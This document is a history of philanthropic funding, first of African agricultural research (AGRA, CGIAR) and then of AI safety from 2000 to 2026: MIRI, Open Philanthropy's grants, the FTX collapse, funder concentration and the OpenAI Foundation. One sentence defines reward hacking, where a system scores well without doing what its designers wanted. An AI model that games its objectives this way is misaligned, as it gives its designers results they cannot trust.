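In 2006 the Gates and Rockefeller foundations launched the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA) with $150 million, two-thirds of it from Gates. *People, institutions, and technology* (Herdt 2012), a personal account of the foundations' agricultural work, counts AGRA as yet another new model. Much of its approach was familiar, including improved seed, fertiliser, credit and advice to farmers. AGRA aimed to double the yields and incomes of 30 million farming households by 2020 and to halve food insecurity in the countries where it worked.

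AGRA's designers had learned from earlier programmes. It had its headquarters in Nairobi and an African chairman, the former United Nations secretary-general Kofi Annan. It paid African scientists to breed African crops such as cassava and sorghum, and supported doctoral training in plant breeding at universities in Ghana and South Africa. It also backed small seed companies and village shops, because new varieties had often failed to reach small farmers in Mexico.

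In 2020 Timothy Wise, a researcher at Tufts University, examined national statistics for AGRA's thirteen main countries. Yields of staple crops had risen by 18 per cent in twelve years, or about 1.4 per cent a year. Doubling them in fourteen years would have taken 5 per cent a year. The number of undernourished people had grown by 30 per cent. AGRA objected that national figures include millions of farmers it never reached and reflect wars, droughts and government policy. This is a fair reason not to blame AGRA for the rise in hunger, but AGRA had promised results on a national scale, and Wise said it had declined to give him its monitoring data.

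AGRA's donors commissioned Mathematica, an American research firm, to evaluate AGRA's work from 2017. The evaluation, released in 2022, found progress with seed companies and government policy, and mixed effects on yields. AGRA had not met its main goal for those years of raising the incomes and food security of nine million smallholders. This finding is harder to dismiss than Wise's, because the evaluators collected evidence from farmers in AGRA's programmes and worked for its funders.

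The Alliance for Food Sovereignty in Africa, a coalition of farmers' and environmental groups, objected to the model itself. It argued that bought seed and fertiliser push small farmers into debt and displace seed they can save, as Carl Sauer had warned about Mexican maize in 1941. In 2021 it asked donors to stop funding AGRA and to support farming that uses fewer purchased inputs. The following year AGRA dropped "Green Revolution" from its name and promised more attention to climate and soil, but kept its emphasis on seed and markets. The Gates Foundation renewed its support. Large foundations had funded the feminists of the Cairo conference, so they could presumably also have paid for a serious trial of the coalition's methods beside their own. Both sides would have learned more from that than from another exchange of reports.

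### What grantees needed when the founder left

McCalla argues that productive research depends on a stable home for scientists, the laboratories and fields they work in, and core money to keep both running. He knows of no good research organisation that has lasted on short projects alone. He wrote the paper as a consultant to the Gates Foundation, which chose not to publish it but let him do so.

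India's agricultural institutes, which the government owned and paid for, met all three conditions. Herdt says that in the 1980s the Indian government and the foundation agreed that the foundation's scientists had done their job and were no longer needed. That was about thirty years after the programme began, far longer than most grants last. The American demography centres, which were housed in universities, also survived after losing their founding patron, but they studied different subjects.

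CGIAR's centres had excellent laboratories and international staff but no government behind them, so the loss of core money hurt them more. The founders withdrew over about ten years, and the World Bank and USAID made long commitments in their place. The centres were in danger later, when those donors changed how they gave. Even if a centre weakened, though, much of the capacity it had built would last. By 1983 the centres had trained more than 16,000 scientists, and in the 1980s they held over a third of the world's collections of plant genetic material, including the kind of landraces Sauer had feared losing.

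Poorer countries gained much less from this. CGIAR's varieties need national scientists to test and adapt them, and in the 1980s small research services in eastern and southern Africa complained that one centre after another was demanding attention for its own crop. CGIAR had a centre for strengthening national research, ISNAR in The Hague, but closed it in 2004 after reviewers found that it had achieved only modest results in twenty years. McCalla says donors had badly underfunded it.

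The foundations' training seems to have lasted best where governments kept paying the people trained. Between 1981 and 2016 middle-income countries raised their share of the world's public agricultural research spending from 37 to 59 per cent, while the low-income countries' share stayed at about 2 per cent. This comparison can't show how much the grants added, because richer countries might have built good research services without any foundation. Low government spending is still a problem for AGRA, which continues to get most of its money from one foundation. A plant breeder who earns a doctorate in Ghana needs a salary and a trial field when the grant ends, and many African governments spend too little on research to promise either.

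## AI safety funding, 2000 to 2022: a field grows on a few donors

### Private backers, 2000 to 2014

AI safety started with almost no institutions, whereas the Rockefeller and Ford foundations had entered fields where ministries and universities already employed breeders, doctors and demographers. According to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The founders first wanted to speed up the arrival of an AI more capable than people. That aim changed in 2005, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, after the staff realised that such a system might wipe people out.

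Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was an early large donor. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* reports that he offered $100,000 in matching funds in 2006 and half of a $400,000 matching fund in 2007. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists his foundation's lifetime total as $1,627,000. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, has given about the same in his own name. He also co-founded two bodies that study threats to human survival, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money, later gave MIRI $3.4 million.

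MIRI also had many smaller donors. Its executive director, Soares (2015), reported raising $631,957 from 263 donors in one summer, an average of about $2,400 each. MIRI's total income that year was $1.6 million, which could support a small staff but not a whole research field.

The same circle also paid for AI development. Campos and Schiff report that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who became the company's first investor.

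### Musk's gift and a regular grantmaker

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million. The institute invited AI safety research proposals worldwide, and 37 of nearly 300 teams shared about $7 million, including some $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy. Many applicants were university computer scientists who had previously had no reason to write a proposal on the subject. That December Musk and other backers pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory, though OpenAI later said it had received only about $135 million in donations.

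Steadier money came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna had developed with the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, had published a long criticism of MIRI in 2012. From 2016 he built a grants programme on AI risk, which had given out $330 million by 2023. Campos and Schiff describe a shift of power in 2015 and 2016 from MIRI's circle to people with more hopeful assumptions. Karnofsky and two researchers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, expected AI to improve gradually and thought that ordinary experiments could make it safer.

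### How Open Philanthropy chose

Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, which accepts many failures in return for an occasional huge success. But a grant that does harm is worse than one that merely fails. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* compares two invented grants of $1 million. The first has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is

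$$0.4 \times 100 = 40.$$

The second has the same chance of success, plus a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm:

$$0.4 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 100 = 20.$$

If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, a grant that is twice as likely to help as to harm is worth half as much as one that is equally likely to help but carries no risk of harm. Open Philanthropy faced this problem more often in AI policy than in technical research. For instance, it could not tell whether tighter regulation in America and Europe would reduce the danger or let countries with lower standards take the lead. Research, training and advice therefore looked like better bets than campaigning for a particular law.

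Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's case studies of field growth, had run MIRI until 2015. Besides bioethics, he studied cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology. He thought both had probably stunted their growth by seeking public attention before doing much science, and by disparaging scientists in neighbouring fields. Open Philanthropy had made a similar complaint about MIRI in 2016, saying that MIRI's manner put mainstream AI researchers off the subject. Both judgements were reasons to work inside mainstream machine learning.

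In Open Philanthropy's case studies, the environmental and animal movements had grown mostly through many small funders, while American conservatives had built their legal movement with a few large ones, who criticised and changed their own strategy. Open Philanthropy followed the conservatives' model. The studies came out in April 2017, after its first grants, so they probably confirmed its approach more than they shaped it.

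Open Philanthropy then used most of the standard funding methods. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million to start a centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and in 2019 it gave $55 million for a centre on technology and security at Georgetown University. From 2018 it paid fellowships to doctoral students in machine learning. It also gave $150,000 through MIRI for stipends to programmers who wanted to spend three to six months moving into AI safety. In late 2021 it asked for proposals on alignment, meaning work to make AI systems do what people intend. It required the projects to work with deep learning systems, which are large neural networks trained on data and are used in all leading AI systems.

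These grants shaped the field's direction even when grantees chose their own research. A fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning produces machine learning researchers, and a mathematician could not apply to the 2021 call with a proposal on ideal reasoning.

The most disputed grant was Open Philanthropy's $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, which brought Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. Critics say it helped a company that sped up the technology Open Philanthropy feared. Campos and Schiff report the reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere or slightly earlier, so the grant gave Open Philanthropy a say in OpenAI's safety work while doing little to speed up the technology. But if OpenAI could easily have replaced the money, the grant gave Open Philanthropy little leverage beyond the board seat.

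### Mathematics that lost ground

MIRI's main research after 2013 was a mathematical programme called Agent Foundations, on how an ideal reasoner should think and act. One problem it studied was logical uncertainty. The trillionth digit of π is fixed, so under ordinary probability theory each possible value has a probability of 0 or 1, but someone who hasn't computed the digit should give each value 10 per cent. MIRI wanted a general rule for such cases, because a real AI would also have to act before it had finished calculating. MIRI also studied how a system could reason reliably about programs like itself.

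In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed five of MIRI's best recent results. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah) and eight outside academics reviewed the work, and a programme officer spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda. The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared the total output to what a clever but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore declined to give $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

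It gave $500,000 anyway, because it was unsure of its own judgement, wanted a diversity of approaches in the field, and thought traditional funders were less likely to support MIRI than the other candidates for its grants. It also credited MIRI with raising the problem early.

All four advisers had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out a rival agenda, so they were not neutral. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists its five problems, among them reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. But Christiano had worked with MIRI and was the most optimistic of the four. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. That may have been true, but it left an outside funder with no way to tell good work from bad.

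Open Philanthropy's support then grew quickly. In 2017 it received a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical uncertainty from one outstanding machine learning researcher. It renewed the grant early, though most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, a committee set the size of the next award by combining its members' judgements. MIRI (2020) announced the largest award.

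| Year | Grant | Term | Share of MIRI's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | about a quarter |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | aim of about half |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | added to the 2017 grant |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | about 60 per cent, with money from 2019 |

In December 2020, eight months after MIRI announced the biggest grant, its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that its main effort had "largely failed". This partly secret project, begun in 2017, sought a basis for safe AI that did not rely on standard machine learning. Soares could not say whether the theory, the execution or the difficulty of the problem was to blame, but he said the work was going too slowly given how soon he expected very capable AI. MIRI's older mathematical work continued on a smaller scale. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities because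 it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time (MIRI, 2024).

This line of research lost standing because its results disappointed the people doing it, and because deep learning advanced quickly, which was when the advisers had expected the research to be least useful. Lack of money doesn't explain the decline. In 2016 Soares had said that with $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves he would stop spending extra time on fundraising, and MIRI spent more than $7.4 million in 2020.

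Money had more effect on the relative position of MIRI's mathematical approach. Open Philanthropy's five grants to MIRI, including the one for stipends, came to about $14.8 million, under 5 per cent of what it had given the field by 2023. Most students Open Philanthropy supported were learning other subjects. If it had also funded fellowships in logic and decision theory, more people might have been testing the mathematical approach when MIRI lost confidence in it.

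MIRI depended on Open Philanthropy less than the 60 per cent figure suggests. Open Philanthropy's total grants to MIRI had risen only to $15.9 million by April 2026, so its large grants effectively ended with the 2020 award. But MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous cryptocurrency investor, who gave in 2018 and 2021, ahead of Open Philanthropy among its largest contributors. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave $5.4 million. MIRI could turn to other funders, which Emerson's account treats as reducing dependence, although it was lucky that its supporters had grown rich at that time.

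### Interpretability, which gained

A neural network learns millions or billions of numbers from data instead of following rules written by programmers. Interpretability research tries to work out what the network computes with those numbers. Olah, one of the four advisers of 2016, led much of this work at Google and then OpenAI. By 2020 his team had found units in image-recognition networks that responded to curves, and had traced how the networks combined them to detect larger objects. In 2021 he joined Anthropic, an AI company founded by Amodei and other former OpenAI staff, where his team applied similar methods to small language models.

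Grants for interpretability came after companies had paid for several years of published research. Olah wrote the interpretability section of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals. The order of events suggests that the grantmaker found a promising line of research and helped it spread into universities. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggested that universities might be particularly well suited to such work.

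The same donors had also supported interpretability as investors. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of AI Safety* (2022) that Anthropic had raised $704 million, mostly from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. That money paid for building large models as well as studying them. Interpretability would probably have grown without these investors, because neural networks were spreading widely and were poorly understood, but less of the research would have happened inside AI companies.

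The four advisers therefore benefited from the field's new direction. Olah's method became a standard part of it, and Amodei and Christiano both led safety work at OpenAI. An outsider could conclude either that a clique rewarded itself or that the funder picked good advisers. MIRI's own assessment of its 2017 project supports the second view, at least for that project.

### A "near-monoculture"

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson said that AI safety was a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff trace this partly to the rationalists, an online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings, and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given sum. Much of the field's research appeared on the community's own forums, without formal peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that this freed the field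 from some of academia's problems, but perhaps also lost it some of academia's strengths.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined four activities that keep the community going: forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Their imagined student joins a university club, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and takes a job at an AI company. She then notices that the people who shaped her decisions, without having to order her to agree, are also shaping public policy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that the study found heavy reliance on trust and reputation. This reliance can lead a closed circle to misjudge people, though the same can happen in a university department. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that AI safety was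 more uniform than other fields of its size.

Some researchers dispute the charge. One contributor to *Intellectual Diversity in AI Safety* had taken up AI safety before reading Bostrom, and despite disliking MIRI's approach. Open Philanthropy also kept funding MIRI partly because MIRI disagreed with everyone else, although the funder still chose which dissenting views to support.

The second complaint is that donors ignored harms already happening, such as biased algorithms and invasions of privacy. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that a field meant to prevent harm from AI should include work on these problems, and finds that many of its members treat such work as marginal. Open Philanthropy's criteria support the complaint, since the organisation funded policy work only if it expected the work to improve the outcome of "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial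 Revolution.

Open Philanthropy replied that relatively few people working on AI policy shared this focus, since most thought such risks too speculative or too distant. Other donors were funding work on present harms, and Gebru's research institute opened in 2021 with $3.7 million from several foundations, including Ford and Rockefeller. Campos and Schiff think that AI ethics, the field concerned with these harms, was unusually successful at getting policymakers' attention. That one funder neglected a subject is therefore weak evidence that everyone did. The reply that nobody else would pay is also too strong in the case of MIRI, which private donors had kept going for sixteen years. It holds better for the centres and fellowships, which needed far more money than enthusiasts could give. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field has since widened to include work on governance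 and on the systems around AI models.

### The warning from biosecurity

Open Philanthropy had the same effect, faster, in biosecurity, a field that already existed. In 2019 Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that its money was changing the field, which covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. Open Philanthropy gave priority to global biological catastrophes, which Lentzos considered among the least likely events. She wrote that its large grants to a few chosen groups were absorbing much of the field's experienced staff and might permanently narrow its thinking. She also objected that the money came from a body that did not answer to any government.

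Some effective altruists took her seriously. One of them had talked to biosecurity researchers, who were glad of a new funder but uneasy about how suddenly it had changed which projects could get money. Some established researchers had switched topics, so the funder had influenced what people worked on as well as selecting researchers who already agreed with it.

An adviser to philanthropists answered that government money steers research too, and elected governments tend to neglect dangers beyond the next election. Others asked how unlikely a catastrophe must be before one can ignore it, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion deaths has the same expected toll as a certain loss of a million lives. The Covid-19 pandemic, which began within a year of Lentzos's article, made global disasters look less remote but did not settle whether engineered germs deserved so much of the field's attention.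 *How well-funded is biosecurity philanthropy?* later reported that little philanthropic money had gone to reducing the global risks or to policy advocacy. Open Philanthropy therefore had some grounds for thinking the subject neglected, but Lentzos's complaint about who was left to study everything else still applied.

### November 2022

For most of 2022 AI safety seemed to be gaining a second big funder. Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund that February. The fund hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and by the end of June it had committed about $132 million to AI, pandemics and other causes. It let chosen individuals make grants from part of its budget, a practice called regranting. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, had led Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI in 2016, so the two funders' judgements were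 not fully independent.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, a day after Beckstead's team resigned. The fund had been offering prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its assumptions about AI. In an update to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead wrote that it now seemed "very unlikely" that anyone would pay them. People who had been promised other grants were also unlikely to be paid, and those who had left jobs because of a promised grant were the worst off.

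Grantees who had already been paid risked having to return the money, because a bankrupt company's managers can try to recover what it gave away before it failed. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, decided to return its $1.25 million for the benefit of FTX's creditors. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several effective altruist organisations, later agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. FTX's new managers sought records of some $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco.

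Open Philanthropy filled part of the gap. It invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants, but paused most new commitments on long-term risks while it reconsidered its budget. It also replaced the lost competition with its own, worth $225,000 in total, less than a sixth of the Future Fund's top prize (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Nonlinear, a small charity, offered emergency funding of under $10,000 to grantees who had lost FTX money.

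Two years earlier, MIRI had lost a donor without losing any money. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, was to supply $1.46 million of its 2020 grant, until Open Philanthropy ended its partnership with him. Other funders covered the sum. A large grantmaker can absorb the loss of one donor, but in 2022 the Future Fund's grantees depended on Bankman-Fried's fortune, with no such grantmaker to cover the loss.

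The field's donors were also less independent of each other than it had assumed. Cryptocurrency prices crashed that year, and shares in Meta, the source of much of Moskovitz's wealth, lost nearly two-thirds of their value. Several fortunes therefore shrank together, a risk that a concentration index would not have measured. FTX's grantees lost their funding in about a week, whereas Rockefeller and Ford had taken about ten years to leave the international crop centres.

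## AI safety funding, 2023 to 2026: one dominant funder, then money from AI companies

After FTX failed, no other AI safety funder was close to Open Philanthropy's size. By November 2025, when it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, it was giving more to AI safety than all other known philanthropic funders combined. That has begun to change, because OpenAI and Anthropic have produced charitable fortunes far larger than Moskovitz and Tuna's.

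### How concentrated the field is

Rough public estimates cover eleven funders, several of them little known. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit, and Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and his wife Wendy. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools several donors' money for urgent grants. Manifund is an open regranting website, the Long-Term Future Fund supports individuals and new projects, and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has begun to make grants.

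| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | no estimate |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | no estimate |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
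| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **554** | **1,780** |

Coefficient's share was 72 per cent in 2025. The concentration index for that year is

$$H = \frac{400^2 + 60^2 + 35^2 + 30^2 + 10^2 + 10^2 + 6^2 + 3^2}{554^2} \approx 0.54,$$

or 1.85 effective funders. International crop research had a similar index in the 1960s, when Ford and Rockefeller paid for most of it. Coefficient alone accounts for 0.52 of the 0.54, so the smaller funders hardly matter to the result. If sixty separate donors had each given $1 million in place of Longview's $60 million, the index would still have been 0.53. The 2026 forecasts give Coefficient a share of 56 per cent, an index of 0.38 and 2.65 effective funders.

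All these figures are uncertain. The $400 million covers only grants that Coefficient published. Longview's forecast doubles its first-half growth, and the OpenAI Foundation's is extrapolated from about $130 million of grants. Some money appears twice, because Coefficient gives to BlueDot and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The forecast for Coefficient matters most. If Coefficient gave $600 million in 2026 instead of $1 billion, its share would be 43 per cent and the effective number of funders would be 3.4.

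The 2025 total is at least plausible. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies AI safety received $450 million to $750 million in 2024.

The table leaves out governments and AI companies. Companies employ large safety teams, and counting their salaries would make Coefficient's share much smaller. But a company's safety budget mostly pays its own staff, so it is little help to an outside group that has lost a grant.

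The table understates Coefficient's influence in another respect. Coefficient advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, and its grants database mostly omits what they give on its advice. A new donor who follows Coefficient's recommendations makes the field less dependent on Good Ventures' money, but doesn't add an independent judgement about what to fund.

### Good Ventures leaves some areas

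In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped funding several areas that Open Philanthropy's staff had supported, including wild animal welfare, research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, and organisations in the rationalist community. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the community's main forum, LessWrong, lost one of its main donors.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a programme officer or a trustee turned a proposal down, but Coefficient Giving made the distinction public in 2025. It wrote that it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue, such as conservative groups working on AI policy. The donors make the final decision, even if staff think the work deserves the money.

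After the exit, some people complained that Open Philanthropy had in effect blacklisted the rationalists, who had influenced public debate about AI at least as much as the groups it still funded. Others thought the explanation was more mundane, since the field outside the companies was small and Open Philanthropy had only two people handling technical grants. A list of the proposals it rejected would help to settle the dispute, but nobody has published one.

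The work that lost Good Ventures' support continued. By 2026 Longview ran a fund for research on digital minds, and Macroscopic Ventures was supporting work on the welfare of AI systems. Lightcone Infrastructure had survived and started a grants programme, Lightcone Commons, with initial money from Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund and Moskovitz himself. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the research charity Wild Animal Initiative, said effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. He expects mid-sized donors to matter most for his cause.

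The exit shows that grantees in a field with one main donor can lose their funding for reasons that have little to do with how good their work is, although it didn't suppress a competent approach.

### An unfilled job

Having one dominant funder did more damage in technical research, though nobody intended it. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that the organisation had committed about $50 million to technical AI safety in 2024, a rate of spending he thought in retrospect was "too slow".

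Berger gave two reasons. First, Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire senior people, and its search for an outside expert to run the programme had failed. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed the grants, decided in 2024 to concentrate on tracking AI progress instead, and Peter Favaloro took over late that year. Second, Open Philanthropy was disappointed with its earlier technical grants and was slow to notice that better AI models were making such research more productive by letting researchers test on real systems what they could previously only predict.

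Because the field had one dominant funder, a vacancy there delayed a good part of the outside funding for technical work. Some people in the field believe the shortage of grants helped push safety researchers into the AI companies. The effect is hard to measure because many would have gone anyway, since the companies pay well and have the strongest models.

Open Philanthropy tried to catch up in early 2025 with a request for proposals that offered at least $40 million over a few months, nearly as much as its technical spending in all of 2024. The request listed the research directions that Open Philanthropy's staff considered most promising. When one funder supplies most of the money, its list probably influences what young researchers think the field is about more than any journal or conference does. But a call this large also attracts people who would never have applied otherwise, and more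 of their proposals can succeed.

Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it and Good Ventures made up "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and that other funders could correct its "blind spots". It gave the example of technical research, where it was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making independent grants before Coefficient Giving scaled up its own. That fund has raised only about $30 million in three years, so it could make up for at most a small part of the delay.

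### A ceiling on one funder's share

Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. Such a rule ties what they accept from Coefficient to what they raise elsewhere. If a group limits Coefficient to a fraction $c$ of its budget and other donors give $X$, the most it can take from Coefficient is

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\,X.$$

If Coefficient's share of a group's funding is capped at half, each dollar from another donor lets the group accept one more dollar from Coefficient. If the cap is 40 per cent, the group can accept another 67 cents. Coefficient calls this an implicit match and gives it as one reason it can usually offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own next dollar. Coefficient made this estimate while seeking new donors, but the arithmetic behind the match is sound.

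The ceiling reduces grantees' dependence on Coefficient, but it also limits their growth. A group that raises $2 million from others can't spend more than $4 million. If every grantee in the 2025 table had received less than half of its listed money from Coefficient, Coefficient's share of the total would have been below 50 per cent, but it was 72. Some groups must therefore be over the ceiling and depend heavily on Coefficient, unless they have income the table doesn't list, such as government contracts or small gifts.

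### Fellows in Washington

Relying on a single donor is most awkward for groups that work on policy, because officials want to know who is paying for advice. Politico raised the question in October 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. In 2022, Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for technology fellows, whose salaries it paid through the new Horizon Institute for Public Service. More than a dozen Horizon fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the chamber's work on AI each had one. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing scheme for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

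Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks that advised Washington. It gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million in 2023 to study AI and biosecurity. It had funded Georgetown's technology centre almost entirely, adding $42 million in 2021 to its founding grant. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that this network would distract lawmakers from present harms such as bias and loss of privacy. She also thought that licensing would entrench companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which could afford to comply.

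Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the funder took no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. He said it funded many policy groups that didn't share its concern with catastrophic risk, and that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies most. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said Horizon did not screen applicants for their beliefs and had no policy goals. He hoped Congress would one day have enough experts of its own to make such fellowships unnecessary. Other organisations also pay for congressional fellows, under a 1970 law.

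An Open Philanthropy page from August 2022 weakens the reply about screening. On it, Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said that the fellowship valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The invitation is closer to choosing sympathetic people than to telling them what to write.

Politico's evidence shows that the network had access, but its results were poor. Berger wrote that the Senate's AI forums of 2023, which at least two Horizon fellows attended, produced no meaningful law in 2024. California's governor vetoed a safety bill, and a well-organised lobby against regulation appeared. Berger wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped and helped to provoke this opposition. Douglas Ensminger, Ford's representative in Delhi in the 1950s, had similar access, but he was helping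 a government that already wanted a population programme.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI, originally a non-profit, moved its business into a for-profit arm in 2019. The non-profit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million a year later, according to Fortune (2026). In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26 per cent of the shares.

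In December 2026 the New York Times obtained the foundation's first tax filing since then, which Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, more than the assets of the Gates Foundation. It can spend this wealth only by selling shares, borrowing against them or collecting dividends.

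Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity. Ellen Aprill, a tax scholar at UCLA, explains why in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* The most important consequence is that the 5 per cent payout rule for private foundations doesn't apply. A private foundation with $167 billion in assets would have to pay out roughly $8 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, although it received its stake only in the autumn.

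The OpenAI Foundation has since sped up its grantmaking. In eight months of 2026 it approved grants worth $1 billion and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing. Much of this is not AI safety money. The foundation announced $100 million for its first programme on disease, and Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, describe more than $125 million for scientific datasets. Another $50 million went to 163 community charities to spend as they liked.

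The foundation's programme closest to AI safety is called AI resilience and is run by Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. His *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four subjects for the programme: engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. When he wrote it, he was finalising more than $130 million of grants. The foundation expects to spend $25 billion on resilience and medical research combined, but has not published a timetable.

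Other charities worry about whether the OpenAI Foundation is independent of the company. *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, January 2026) reported that all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Critics contrasted this with California in the 1990s, where the state made non-profit health insurers that became companies leave their assets to separate foundations. They also pointed to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a drug company but has a fully independent board. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, considers the tie an advantage because the foundation will have more to give away if the company succeeds.

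OpenAI has put pressure on some of its critics. In its lawsuit with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed several charities that had opposed its restructuring, asking for their internal messages and looking for links to Musk. But PICO California, a member of the coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's plans, received $450,000 from OpenAI's foundation with no special limits on its advocacy and said it would stay in the coalition. One grant doesn't prove that the foundation generally tolerates dissent, but it is better evidence than either side's predictions.

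### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a price that valued the company at a record $1.5 trillion. The value of two large promises depends on that price. The company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth $75 billion at that valuation, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, which Pollard puts at $112 billion. As far as is publicly known, the founders' promise is a statement of intent, not a binding contract.

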